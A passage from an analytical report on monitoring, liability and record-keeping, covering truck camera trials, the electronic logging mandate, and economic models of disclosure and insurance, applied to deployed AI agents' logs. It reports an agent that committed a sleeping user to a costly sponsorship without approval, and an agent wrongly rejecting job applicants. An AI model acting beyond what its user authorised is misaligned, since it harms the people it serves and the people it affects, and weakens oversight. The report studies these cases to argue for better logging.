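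The trial also had no control group and no random assignment of drivers, so weather, traffic or a change in routes could have helped reduce events during the coaching. Hickman and Hanowski recommended that later trials keep some drivers in the silent phase throughout. DriveCam, the only vendor to apply, supplied and installed the recorders for free, brought in the two fleets and scored the clips. This made the trial less independent than the term "independent evaluation" suggests.

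There were three collisions before coaching and four during the much longer period with it, far too few to show whether crashes became rarer. Because of "client liability concerns", DriveCam's analysts did not score the collisions. Managers could still watch those clips, but litigation exposure made the safety record less useful because the people trained to identify causes did so only for risky driving that did not end in a crash.

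### What coaching adds to a warning light

Bell, Taylor and colleagues ran a better trial (*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, 2016). They followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites run by two companies from 2012 to 2014. One company serviced oil and gas operations with pickups, and the other delivered goods to convenience stores in refrigerated box trucks. After a baseline period, one group of sites got warning lights, with coaching added later. A second group started with both lights and coaching, then had lights alone. A control group had cameras but no lights or coaching. The researchers randomly assigned the oil and gas service company's 13 sites to groups, but not the delivery company's seven.

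Triggered clips are a flawed measure of risky driving because drivers learn to "drive softer", so the camera triggers less often even if they are still using their phones. Bell and colleagues therefore set a low trigger threshold, kept it constant, and had the vendor score one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day. The main outcome was the share of clips that showed serious risky driving, such as texting or running a stop sign.

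| Period | Sites that received feedback | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Coaching and lights | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The control figure of 9.8% covers both middle periods. The rate fell by 22% even at the control sites, perhaps partly because every site posted a weekly graph of its drivers' overall performance. Without the control group, the full 43% reduction would have looked like the effect of coaching and lights. The reductions at Carriers A and B could easily include a similar background improvement.

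Coaching with lights still did significantly better than either the control condition or lights alone. Lights alone did not do significantly better than the control condition, but that estimate was imprecise. It is compatible with anything from lights cutting the odds of risky driving by almost half to lights increasing them by 43%.

The size of the coaching effect is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.52, which means that coaching with lights cut the odds of serious risky driving by 48% relative to the control sites. The raw counts give a ratio of about 0.72, or a cut of 28%. The published ratio is almost exactly the square of the raw one, as are several others in the paper, so the statistical model may have counted the difference twice. That would exaggerate the effect without changing whether it is statistically significant, so a reduction of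 about a quarter is the safer estimate.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the lights. They flashed after hard braking, swerving and similar manoeuvres, but the outcome also included phone use, which they did not detect. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might do better if the outcome included only harsh manoeuvres. The results apply only to lights that flash after the driver has acted. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research in which collision and lane-departure warnings, which come before the danger, reduced crashes.

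The reduction in serious risky driving lasted after feedback ended, but the improvement in seat belt use was no longer significant. During coaching, the share of clips with someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% at the coached sites, while it rose from 31% to 40% at the control sites. Some new habits may be easier than others for drivers to keep up without supervision.

A later Virginia Tech trial followed 354 drivers at seven fleets through a month of baseline recording, nine months of monitoring and coaching, and two months after the monitoring stopped. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that severe events fell by 64% at one fleet and 37% at another, and that the reductions were 73% and 69% in the final two months. Coaching may have taught lasting habits, but events may also have been falling for some other reason, since the effect of monitoring should not normally grow after monitoring stops.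 Results from two fleets are also weak evidence about the other five. According to Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?*, coaching worked better when it took place within a week of the event.

### Better records without safer roads

The federal ELD mandate of December 2017 let economists study monitoring on a much larger scale, though it covered only drivers' hours. In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

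*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether that happened. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises the method. The researchers used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared smaller carriers, which were more likely to have waited for the deadline, with a control group of eight large carriers. The mandate changed little for the large carriers because they had installed ELDs years earlier.

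Hours violations at single-truck carriers fell by 43%, but their unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a criminology term for offenders switching to a different offence that enforcement does not cover. Suppose a driver used to cover 600 miles by driving for 12 hours at 50 miles an hour, hiding the extra hour in a paper log. With an ELD he has to stop after 11 hours, so he must average almost 55 to arrive on the same day. Carriers usually pay long-distance drivers by the mile or by the load, so delivering less would cost him money. According to the summary, research links fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so driving faster to make up for shorter hours could make the roads less safe.

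The evidence that the electronic logging mandate failed to reduce crashes is stronger than the evidence that it increased them. Eight very large carriers are an imperfect comparison group for drivers who own a single truck, and a busy freight market, rather than the mandate, could have pushed small carriers to drive faster in 2018. Police may also have caught more speeding because electronic logs made hours quicker to check. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that regulators began enforcing the mandate only on 1 April 2018, so the period studied after the change was short. The same article reports that the government could not confirm an improvement in safety.

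The mandate would look like a great success if it were judged by hours violations alone. A clean hours record can also protect a fleet in court, even if the road is no safer, because it removes one of the allegations on which plaintiffs have done well.

Recorded violations can also rise without any change in driving. The Kentucky Transportation Center's *Evaluation of Kentucky's Driver Focus Camera System* (2024) describes a roadside camera that photographs the inside of truck cabs as they enter an inspection station on Interstate 75. Officers use the images to decide which trucks to stop. From 2018 to 2020, they recorded a total of 10 violations for seat belts, phones and texting. In 2022, with the camera, they recorded 446, 417 of them for seat belts, although inspections were only about 25% above the earlier average. The camera let officers see into the cabs, which surely explains the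 increase better than a change in driving does.

The Kentucky evaluation did not measure crashes, and a police camera at one station is very different from a fleet coaching its own drivers. But a fleet that installs cameras faces a similar problem, because in the first year its files may contain far more evidence of bad driving than before, even if its drivers are improving.

### The estimate of 801 lives

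Advocates of cameras often cite a Virginia Tech estimate that in-cab video with coaching could prevent 801 deaths and 25,007 injury crashes a year in the United States. Wendt notes that a vendor sponsored the research. These are modelled figures and not a count of crashes that cameras have prevented. An estimate of this kind takes the number of deaths that the system might affect and multiplies it by the share it would prevent:

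lives saved = relevant deaths × share prevented

The second number, the share of deaths prevented, is the weaker one. To get it from trials like those above, a researcher has to assume that a fall in risky events produces a similar fall in deaths, and that fleets across the country would coach drivers as well as the trial fleets did. If a trial had no control group, part of the reduction might have happened anyway. Halving the share prevented would halve the estimated number of lives saved.

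Monitoring could also reduce deaths without preventing crashes if it gets more drivers to wear seat belts. A vendor's representative told Heavy Duty Trucking that some truckers who die in crashes caused by others were not wearing one. He said that about 30% of drivers at a typical new customer frequently go unbelted, and that the programme usually raises compliance to nearly 100%. Those figures may be accurate for the vendor's customers, but a 2016 survey cited in the Kentucky evaluation found that 86% of drivers of medium and heavy trucks and buses already wore seat belts. Also, most people who die in crashes with large trucks are outside the truck, so the trucker's belt can't protect them.

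A second estimate from the same institute is much lower. Wendt reports that Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains*, a study of video monitoring for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated that equipping every large truck could prevent 63,243 crashes and 293 deaths a year. The higher estimate, 801 deaths, includes buses, which may explain part of the gap. About 5,000 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2019, so 801 would be roughly 16% of them and 293 about 6%. Preventing 293 deaths a year would still be a large benefit, but both estimates depend on an effect on crashes that the trials were too small to measure.

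### How drivers responded

Drivers' low approval scores show that many dislike cameras, but researchers know less about how monitoring affects drivers' health or careers. Some drivers Wendt quotes said continuous recording made them anxious in difficult situations. One said the cameras "actually endanger my safety" because being watched made him nervous. This anxiety could make driving less safe, but none of the trials measured stress.

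These studies give no usable figure for driver turnover. Of the 50 drivers at each carrier in the DriveCam trial, 14 at Carrier A and 9 at Carrier B dropped out of the analysis. Some had quit, but others had faulty recorders or too few weeks of data, and there was no unmonitored group to compare them with. Baker and Hubbard found that as on-board computers spread, fewer drivers owned the trucks they drove, especially on long hauls. Owning a truck gives a driver a reason to take care of it, and carriers had less need for that incentive once they could check how the truck was driven.

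The trials provide much better evidence of gaming. Besides the blocked lenses at Carrier B, Bell and colleagues report discarding 16% of their clips because the view was obstructed, though misaligned cameras accounted for some of these. They also describe an earlier study of ambulance crews in which drivers may have fooled a seat-belt sensor by fastening the belt behind their backs.

Trust in managers may affect how much gaming occurs. Drivers at Carrier A, who had the same recorders as those at Carrier B, blocked the lens in only 10 events. The two safety managers at Carrier A who answered the questionnaire had worked there for an average of almost 19 years. At Carrier B the average was about two years, and the main safety manager had arrived less than a year before. Hickman and Hanowski thought that Carrier B should perhaps have repaired the relationship between drivers and managers before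 installing cameras. Two companies are too few to prove that trust reduces gaming, but the idea is consistent with what drivers told ATRI about wanting clear limits on who watches the footage.

### Device, alert or coaching

None of the video trials compared trucks with recorders to trucks without them. Drivers at Carriers A and B had recorders from the start, and so did Bell and colleagues' control group. Drivers may take more care simply because they know a camera is there, but these trials can't show whether installing one improves safety by itself.

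Coaching has the best evidence, mainly from Bell and colleagues, but they tested it only in combination with lights. The DriveCam trial adds less evidence than its summary suggests. At Carrier A, the 13 drivers who watched their clips with a manager and the 23 who did not both had about 0.7 fewer events per 10,000 miles. This was a 42% improvement for the first group and 34% for the second. Only the first change was statistically significant, which Hickman and Hanowski took as evidence for the power of video.

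At Carrier B, managers often skipped the recommended coaching. Only 1 of the 14 drivers who returned a questionnaire about a session said the manager had shown him the video. Feedback was usually a message to all the drivers, such as a reminder to wear seat belts. These messages may have led some drivers to buckle up, but the blocked lenses make it impossible to know how many.

The coaching sessions took little time. Carrier A's managers held 32 sessions in 13 weeks, and drivers put the typical length at ten minutes, for a total of a little over five hours. Reviewing clips and arranging meetings would add to that, and managers rated coaching as moderately time-consuming. The greater obstacle may be legal, since defence lawyers worry about coaching records that show a driver repeating the same mistake. A fleet that buys cameras only to defend itself in court can save the clips and skip the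 coaching, but it would then be skipping the part of the programme with the best evidence of making drivers safer.

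## What economic models predict about liability and record-keeping

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how liability affects what firms do to prevent harm and what they choose to find out. Most of this work is about accidents and corporate crime in general. A small model of a firm's decision about whether to keep records makes the results easier to apply to trucks and AI agents.

### What a recording is worth in a lawsuit

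Suppose a lawsuit costs a fleet an average of L when nobody recorded the crash. With a recording, a share e of the cases cost nothing because the video clears the driver. A share d cost H, which is more than L, because the video proves him negligent. The rest still cost L. If recording costs c per lawsuit, it pays when

e·L > d·(H − L) + c

The left side is the money saved in cases won because of the video. The right side is the extra money lost in cases the video ruins, plus the cost of the equipment.

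The legal experts in ATRI's camera survey put e at 0.49 and d at 0.39 for driver-facing video. With those figures, and ignoring c, recording pays while H is below about 2.26 times L. This is only an illustration, since the shares are impressions and nobody has measured H and L. For 100 lawsuits with L at $200,000, the totals would be:

| Cases | No recording | Recording, H = $400,000 | Recording, H = $600,000 |
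|---|---|---|---|
| 49 that video would clear | $9.8 million | $0 | $0 |
| 39 in which it would prove negligence | $7.8 million | $15.6 million | $23.4 million |
| 12 that it would not decide | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $20.0 million | $18.0 million | $25.8 million |

The same experts' estimates for road-facing video give a break-even point of 2.75 times L, so a fleet can tolerate worse cases with that camera. ATRI's award figures give a rough idea of how bad such cases get. Awards were about 1.6 times as large in cases alleging speeding and about 2.9 times as large in cases alleging gross negligence. On those numbers, a driver-facing camera is worth having if its worst footage shows speeding, but not if its footage regularly turns an ordinary case into one about gross negligence.

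The cost c can also exceed the savings. In the middle column, recording saves $20,000 per lawsuit, but a fleet that pays $500 a year for each of 100 cameras and faces two lawsuits a year spends $25,000 per lawsuit. It would lose money unless the cameras also saved fuel or prevented crashes.

The case for recording is weaker if, without video, the two sides settle for what the case would cost on average if they knew the truth. H is then exactly 2.26 times L, and video moves money from some cases to others without changing the total. A fleet with average drivers gains from video only if it has been overpaying without it, perhaps because jurors dislike trucking companies or because proving innocence takes expensive experts. A fleet with unusually careful drivers gains anyway, because its settlements no longer reflect everyone else's driving. Careless fleets, which most need monitoring, have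 the most reason to avoid cameras.

### Lost recordings and new lawsuits

The risk of an adverse inference raises the expected cost of having no recording. If a court penalises the missing recording with probability q, and the penalty adds A to the cost of the case, the expected cost is L + q·A. A one-in-ten chance of doubling the cost would raise the break-even point from 2.26 to 2.51 times L.

But the penalty falls mainly on fleets that made a recording and lost it, so it encourages fleets to keep footage but does little to make them record. It could even discourage recording, because a fleet without cameras can't lose footage by mistake.

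The penalty also has to be large to stop deliberate destruction. If H is $600,000 and L is $200,000, a fleet that destroys a damning clip avoids $400,000. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, only a penalty above $4 million would deter it. Few adverse inferences would cost that much in a $200,000 case, which is an argument for the harsher sanctions judges can impose for intentional destruction.

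The model so far assumes that the victim sues either way. That is reasonable for truck crashes, since people notice when a truck hits them. Now suppose that a record also reveals harm that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and so adds n new lawsuits for each existing one, at a cost of N each. Recording then pays when

e·L > d·(H − L) + c + n·N

If H and N are both $400,000, the $20,000 saving per lawsuit disappears once the record creates one new lawsuit for every twenty existing ones.

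This term could be much larger for AI agents. An agent that screens job applications might misread foreign degrees and reject 300 qualified people. They would have no reason to suspect an error when they got the rejection email, and the agent's log may be the only evidence of it. Even if the log let the employer win every existing lawsuit, it would save no more than L per lawsuit, so keeping it can't be worthwhile on legal grounds alone once n·N exceeds L.

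A log can also lead to new lawsuits when it passes from one plaintiff to another. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), who modelled confidential settlements, list three benefits that supporters of openness claim for third parties: other injured people realise they have a case, later plaintiffs save money by sharing evidence, and the public avoids further danger. Supporters of secrecy answer that shared evidence invites nuisance suits and exposes private information. The first two benefits hurt the defendant, so it should be willing to pay extra to settle the first case confidentially.

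Deployers have a strong reason to log anyway, because engineers need logs to find faults. That benefit could easily outweigh the cost of storage and make c negative. But most of the benefit comes in the first days or weeks, while the legal risk lasts as long as someone can sue. The model therefore predicts detailed logs that deployers delete early, more than agents that run without logs.

### When it pays to find out

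A firm has to look for a danger before it can fix it, and whether liability encourages it to look depends partly on the legal rule. Strict liability, unlike negligence, makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful.

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) studies firms that can pay to learn how much harm they might do. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014) reports Shavell's finding that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule. The 2014 paper also reports Louis Kaplow and Shavell's finding that negligence can make firms spend too much on information.

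An example with invented numbers shows why. A firm faces a 10% chance of an accident, which would do either $100,000 or $900,000 of damage, with equal probability. A $30,000 precaution would prevent it. A firm that doesn't know which case it is in expects $50,000 of damage and buys the precaution. A firm that finds out buys it only in the $900,000 case and otherwise accepts an expected loss of $10,000, so its average cost is $20,000. Under strict liability, the information is worth $10,000 to both the firm and society. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing in the $100,000 case, because skipping a $30,000 precaution against a $10,000 expected loss is reasonable. The informed firm's average cost falls to $15,000, so the information is worth $15,000 to it, $5,000 more than to society.

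Shavell's model seems far too optimistic given the advice defence lawyers give. It assumes that a firm learns about the risk privately and that victims will sue after an accident whatever the firm has learned. If courts instead punish firms for risks they knew about and ignored, but excuse firms that never looked, firms benefit from not looking. A negligence rule can avoid this by treating the failure to look as negligence.

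Insurance can also discourage firms from investigating their own risks. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, information is free, but risk-averse firms may still refuse it. A firm that has not investigated can buy insurance at a price based on average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that it is dangerous and face a much higher price. Economists call this possibility classification risk, and firms that fear it enough may choose not to investigate.

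In a 1994 article on corporate crime, Jennifer Arlen dropped the assumption that victims always find out about wrongdoing, and argued that strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its employees. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) extended the argument. Monitoring lowers a company's expected liability by deterring some wrongdoing, but raises it by making the authorities more likely to discover the rest. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that tapes its brokers' phone calls. Taping deters some brokers from committing fraud, but prosecutors can use the tapes against the firm when others commit it anyway.

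In their numerical example, if the firm does not monitor, five employees each commit a wrong, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of one in five. If the firm monitors, three employees commit a wrong, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. If the fine for each detected wrong is F, the firm expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine widens this gap and makes monitoring less attractive.

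Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to treat firms more leniently if they monitor. The table uses their probabilities, along with invented figures of $100,000 for the harm from each wrong and $50,000 for the cost of monitoring.

| Rule | Fine for each detected wrong | Firm's cost without monitoring | Firm's cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
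| Duty to monitor | $500,000, or nothing if the firm monitors | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Composite | $500,000, or $200,000 if the firm monitors | $500,000 | $350,000 |
| Cost to society | n/a | $500,000 | $350,000 |

Strict liability leads the firm to stop monitoring, although monitoring would save society $150,000. A duty to monitor fixes this, but the firm then pays only $50,000 for an activity that costs society $350,000, so it will do too much of it. The composite rule, which Arlen and Kraakman favour, reduces the fine for firms that monitor but does not eliminate it. In this example, it makes the firm's costs equal to society's in both columns.

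A duty to monitor also makes the threat of monitoring believable. Brokers can't tell whether anyone will listen to the tapes, and once they are behaving well, a strictly liable firm can save money and avoid bad news by not listening. If the firm can escape some liability only by reviewing the tapes, it has a reason to review them. Courts would have to judge what counts as proper monitoring, which is hard when the monitoring depends on human effort. But Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly drawn duty would produce some monitoring where strict liability might produce none.

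They wrote mainly about intentional wrongdoing that employees hide, so truck crashes fit their analysis poorly. A camera changes what the plaintiff can prove about a crash but barely changes the chance that anyone discovers it, so the fleet worries more about H than about n. The job-screening agent is much closer to the taped brokers, because the log may determine whether anyone learns of the harm. But the threat of punishment doesn't make software behave better, so monitoring an agent prevents harm only if someone stops the agent or repairs the fault. A deployer that stores its logs without reading them therefore takes on the legal risk of monitoring without reducing harm.

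### What silence reveals

A firm that already has a record must decide whether to show it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why hiding it may not work. If everyone knows that a seller has information about its product, and the seller can prove what it knows at no cost, the seller with the best news will disclose it. Buyers will then assume that any silent seller has something worse, so the seller with the next-best news discloses too. This continues until only the seller with the worst news is silent, and buyers can infer that its news is the worst.

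Shavell's *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (1989) applies similar reasoning to plaintiffs who know more than defendants about what their cases are worth. In its model, plaintiffs with strong cases reveal their evidence and settle for more, while those whose expected judgments fall below a threshold stay silent and still settle. By the same reasoning, a fleet with favorable footage should send it to the other side early, which fits the stories of claims that end on the day of the crash.

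When some fleets have no cameras, it is harder to tell whether a fleet that produces no video is hiding it. Suppose 100 fleets have each had a crash, half of all footage helps the fleet, and fleets show only footage that helps them. If 40 of the fleets have cameras, 20 show footage and 80 don't. Of those 80, 20 (25%) are hiding bad footage. If 90 have cameras, 55 show nothing, and 45 of those (82%) are hiding bad footage. As cameras spread, a plaintiff therefore has more reason to suspect a fleet that claims to have no video, even if the claim is true.

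Discovery limits this game, because a fleet operator that obeys the law can't withhold existing footage once the plaintiff asks for it. The operator can still choose not to record, or delete footage before the duty to preserve it begins. The easier it is for a plaintiff to obtain records, the more a firm worried about liability focuses on those earlier choices.

Silence can also be good news when investors may sue a company for hiding problems. In *No news is good news* (2016), investors expect a company with bad news to reveal it to avoid a lawsuit, so a manager with moderately good news may prefer to stay quiet and save the cost of disclosure. The manager discloses when the market badly undervalues the company. An AI company's silence would reassure its customers only if they believed that it would suffer for concealing failures and that it looks for them, because customers can learn nothing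 from the silence of a company that never looks.

### Firms that cannot pay

These predictions assume that the firm can pay the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms that can't. A firm with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all it can lose. It may therefore take too little care, and engage in risky activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. In an extreme example from trucking, a plaintiff won a $411 million verdict against Top Auto Express and received $1 million.

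Shavell found that firms unable to pay for all the harm they might cause have a stronger incentive to take precautions under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $20,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $1 million accident from 10% to 5%. It is worth buying because it prevents an expected $50,000 of harm. But a strictly liable firm with $300,000 in assets wouldn't buy it, because its expected liability would fall by only 5% of $300,000, or $15,000. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, the firm would buy it, because doing so would remove its entire expected liability of 10% of $300,000, or $30,000.

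A damning video can't make matters worse for a firm worth less than L, because the firm would lose everything either way. The firm also has little to gain from a favorable recording, which can protect only the assets it has, and almost no reason to pay someone to prevent crashes. Weak finances should therefore make a firm unwilling to spend money on monitoring, but they don't necessarily lead it to destroy evidence.

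Insurance doesn't solve this by itself, because a firm with few assets may sensibly buy too little or none. Shavell calculates that if a firm with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell (2005) examined two remedies, requiring firms to hold minimum assets and requiring them to buy liability insurance.

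Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how much care the firm takes. Shavell's 1986 paper distinguishes safety devices, which an insurer can verify easily, from the training of operators, which it may be unable to judge. Similarly, an insurer of a truck fleet can easily check that a truck has a camera but will struggle to check whether managers coach drivers well. With an AI agent, an insurer can more easily confirm that logging is switched on than that anyone competent reads the logs. Insurers are therefore better able to promote recording than monitoring, though monitoring is what prevents harm.

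*A structural model of safety and safety regulation* (Savage, 2011) models this problem in trucking. One group of carriers considers damage to the truck, damage to the cargo and the harm to bystanders that the law makes it pay for. The other group, which Savage calls "myopic", considers only its own losses, because bankruptcy law can protect it from the other claims. If a crash would do $100,000 of damage to the carrier and $900,000 to everyone else who can claim, a carrier in the first group would pay up to $1,000 to reduce the risk of a crash by a tenth of a percentage point, while a myopic carrier would pay up to $100.

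Myopic carriers can then charge less and survive, especially where customers don't mind an occasional lost load. Savage cites a study that found the worst crash rates among carriers of goods such as grain, livestock feed and coal, which are cheap, hard to damage or not hazardous. That fits the model, though other differences between trades could also explain it. Savage considers a policy of making shippers pay when the carrier can't, which would give a solvent company a reason to check on an insolvent one. Claims against freight brokers have a similar effect. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a claim against a large developer or deployer when a small contractor ran the agent.

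### The dispute over tort law for AI

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made one of the best-known cases for stronger liability in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI, as they do to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under negligence, a victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and nobody may yet know what the right precautions are. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for them. Arlen and Kraakman make a similar argument about preventive measures in general, on the grounds that a firm usually knows more about its options than a court does.

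Weil also addressed firms that cannot pay damages. No company could compensate the victims of a true catastrophe, so the threat of a later lawsuit would deter companies too little. He proposed compulsory insurance, as well as punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, even if the developer showed no malice.

Strict liability would change the value of records, an effect that the usual argument about innovation and safety misses. Proof that a developer was careful is no defence to a strict liability claim, so logs that provide it would be worth less to the developer. Evidence of carelessness would not increase compensatory damages either, so the developer would have less to fear from its own safety reviews. Records that show whether the system caused the harm would still matter. If the harm would go undetected without them, the developer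 would again face the full disincentive to keep records that Arlen describes.

Weil's punitive damages would again make some records a legal risk for the developers that keep them. The difference between a minor fault and a near-catastrophe may appear only in a developer's logs and internal analysis, so a developer that investigates thoroughly could turn a modest claim against it into an enormous one. Developers that investigate would also prevent more near-catastrophes, so this objection isn't decisive, but the proposal would work better if it reduced punitive damages for developers that monitor and report.

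Punitive damages for firms that fail to monitor could encourage monitoring without taking money from victims. Using Arlen and Kraakman's numbers, if every firm pays $100,000 in compensation for each detected wrong, a firm that monitors expects to pay $150,000 in compensation plus $50,000 for the monitoring. A firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay $100,000 plus any punitive damages. Monitoring would therefore be cheaper if the punitive damages were more than $100,000.

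Critics of strict liability object that developers can't foresee or control everything users do with their systems. They also worry that unpredictable liability would discourage useful products or send developers to jurisdictions with lighter liability rules. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, shares some of these concerns but does not conclude that developers should escape liability. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction between person and agent as the main evidence, and find where the agent departed from what the person had authorised.

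In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A good log could show whether the agent asked him to approve the sponsorship, and so whether the loss resulted more from his mistake or the developer's.

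Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would make developers responsible for building systems that check constraints, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep forensic logs. Logging would be part of the standard of care, so a developer could no longer protect itself by building an agent that leaves no trace. Confirming important steps would also let someone intervene before harm occurs. But a victim has to suspect something before anyone opens the log, so the standard does more for the Davos customer than for the rejected job applicants. To reach harms like theirs, it would need a duty to review logs as well as keep them.

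### Rules that protect candid records

Lawmakers can also encourage record-keeping by granting a privilege that limits the use of records in court, which reduces d and n in the model. If a fleet could use favorable footage and block unfavorable footage, recording would be worthwhile whenever e·L exceeded c, but that rule would be grossly unfair to victims, and real privileges are narrower.

US airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the recording and publishes the relevant parts of the transcript, but it cannot release the audio to the public. Federal law generally stops the parties to a lawsuit from obtaining the audio or the unpublished parts of the transcript through discovery. A judge can listen privately and let the parties obtain more if one of them could not otherwise get a fair trial. The Federal Aviation Administration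 does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

This arrangement protects pilots' privacy while still letting the public learn why an aircraft crashed. It depends on a rule that requires the recording and an independent investigator who hears all of it. Truck fleets and AI deployers mostly lack these, and a privilege alone would not provide either one.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer comparison, because hospitals choose whether to take part. The Act generally protects a hospital's analysis of errors from subpoenas and discovery if the hospital sends it to an outside patient safety organisation. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records. For example, an injured patient can find out which drug the nurse gave, but may be unable to see the hospital's study of why nurses kept confusing it with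 another drug.

Patients' lawyers object that the privilege hides the best evidence that a hospital knew of a danger. The objection is strong because such knowledge can separate an honest mistake from recklessness. Hospitals answer that without the privilege the study would not exist, but nobody can check this in a particular case. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use the privilege to withhold adverse incident reports that state law required them to keep and that the state constitution gives patients a right to see.

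The hospital rule would suit trucking fairly well. The injured person could still get video of the crash, while the coaching notes would be private. Under that rule, the analysts in the DriveCam trial might have scored the collisions they left out because of liability concerns. But a fleet could also warn the same driver six times, leave him on the road and keep the warnings from the jury.

A privilege also gives a firm no reason to act on what it finds. At least 18 states had some form of privilege for environmental audits by the end of 1996, and some gave immunity to firms that disclosed and corrected the violations they detected. Arlen and Kraakman judged the audit privileges flawed because they did not give firms adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Their composite rule implies that a firm should receive protection only if it does these things.

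For an AI agent, that could mean protecting a deployer's internal reviews only if the deployer preserves the original log, reports serious failures to an outside body and tells the people affected. Telling them matters most when they can't see the harm themselves. The employer in the earlier example could offer to hand over its full log on request and still never hear from the 300 applicants, because none of them knows there is anything to ask for.

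## What deployed AI agents record today

An employer may not have a full log to hand over. By default, some widely used agent products give a company little more than an outline of what its agents did, and the fuller record may last only 30 days.

### The default settings of three products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it saved a transcript of each session on that computer for 30 days so that the user could resume the session later. The transcript is plain text, so anyone with access to the user's files can read it and probably alter it. Anthropic also keeps session data on its own servers. The retention period is 30 days for business customers on standard terms and for consumers who don't let Anthropic train models on their data, and five years for consumers who do.

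An employer that wants one log of Claude Code use across all its staff has to switch on a separate export. Until then, Claude Code sends nothing to the employer's systems, according to the monitoring company SigNoz. Anthropic says the export covers each model request and tool execution, along with usage counts and costs. By default, it leaves out the text of prompts and the content of tool calls. Coralogix, another monitoring company, says this is to limit the volume of logs and the exposure of sensitive text.

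Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has similar defaults. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a company receives no events until an administrator connects a system to collect them through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting such data. The events record each tool call, whether it succeeded and whether a user approved it. In current versions, they omit prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the company turns those on. Events from scheduled tasks that run in the cloud omit them even then. Nobody is likely to be watching a scheduled task, so a company needs the detail most in those sessions.

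OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, can export similar events. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes events that record the length of each prompt, with the text redacted by default. They also record whether each tool call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether a user or a preset rule made that decision. The source of the decision could matter in a lawsuit, because a manager's approval and an automatic one can otherwise look the same.

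Suppose the bookkeeping firm whose agent paid a forged invoice had used Cowork and exported only the default events:

| What an investigator would ask | What the events would show |
|---|---|
| Who was using the agent? | The user's email address |
| Which model was running? | Its name |
| Did the agent act? | A tool call, how long it took and whether it succeeded |
| Did anyone approve the action? | Yes, a user did |
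| What had the clerk asked for? | That the clerk sent a prompt, but not what it said |
| Whom did the agent pay, and how much? | Nothing |
| Did it have the right account number on file? | Nothing |

The firm could prove that someone had approved an action, but not what the action was. To learn more, it would need the fuller session data. If that data were kept for 30 days, the default for Claude Code's transcripts, it could be gone before the real supplier asked about the unpaid invoice.

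### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for automating office work. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed trace. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many of the business products, public documents did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

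Staufer and colleagues drew these counts from public information and some demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They invited every company to correct its entry, but the companies behind only four of the 30 agents commented substantively. A developer may well store far more than it shows its users. The index is therefore good evidence of what a customer can find out before buying an agent, but weak evidence of what a developer would have to hand over in discovery.

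### What an auditor needs

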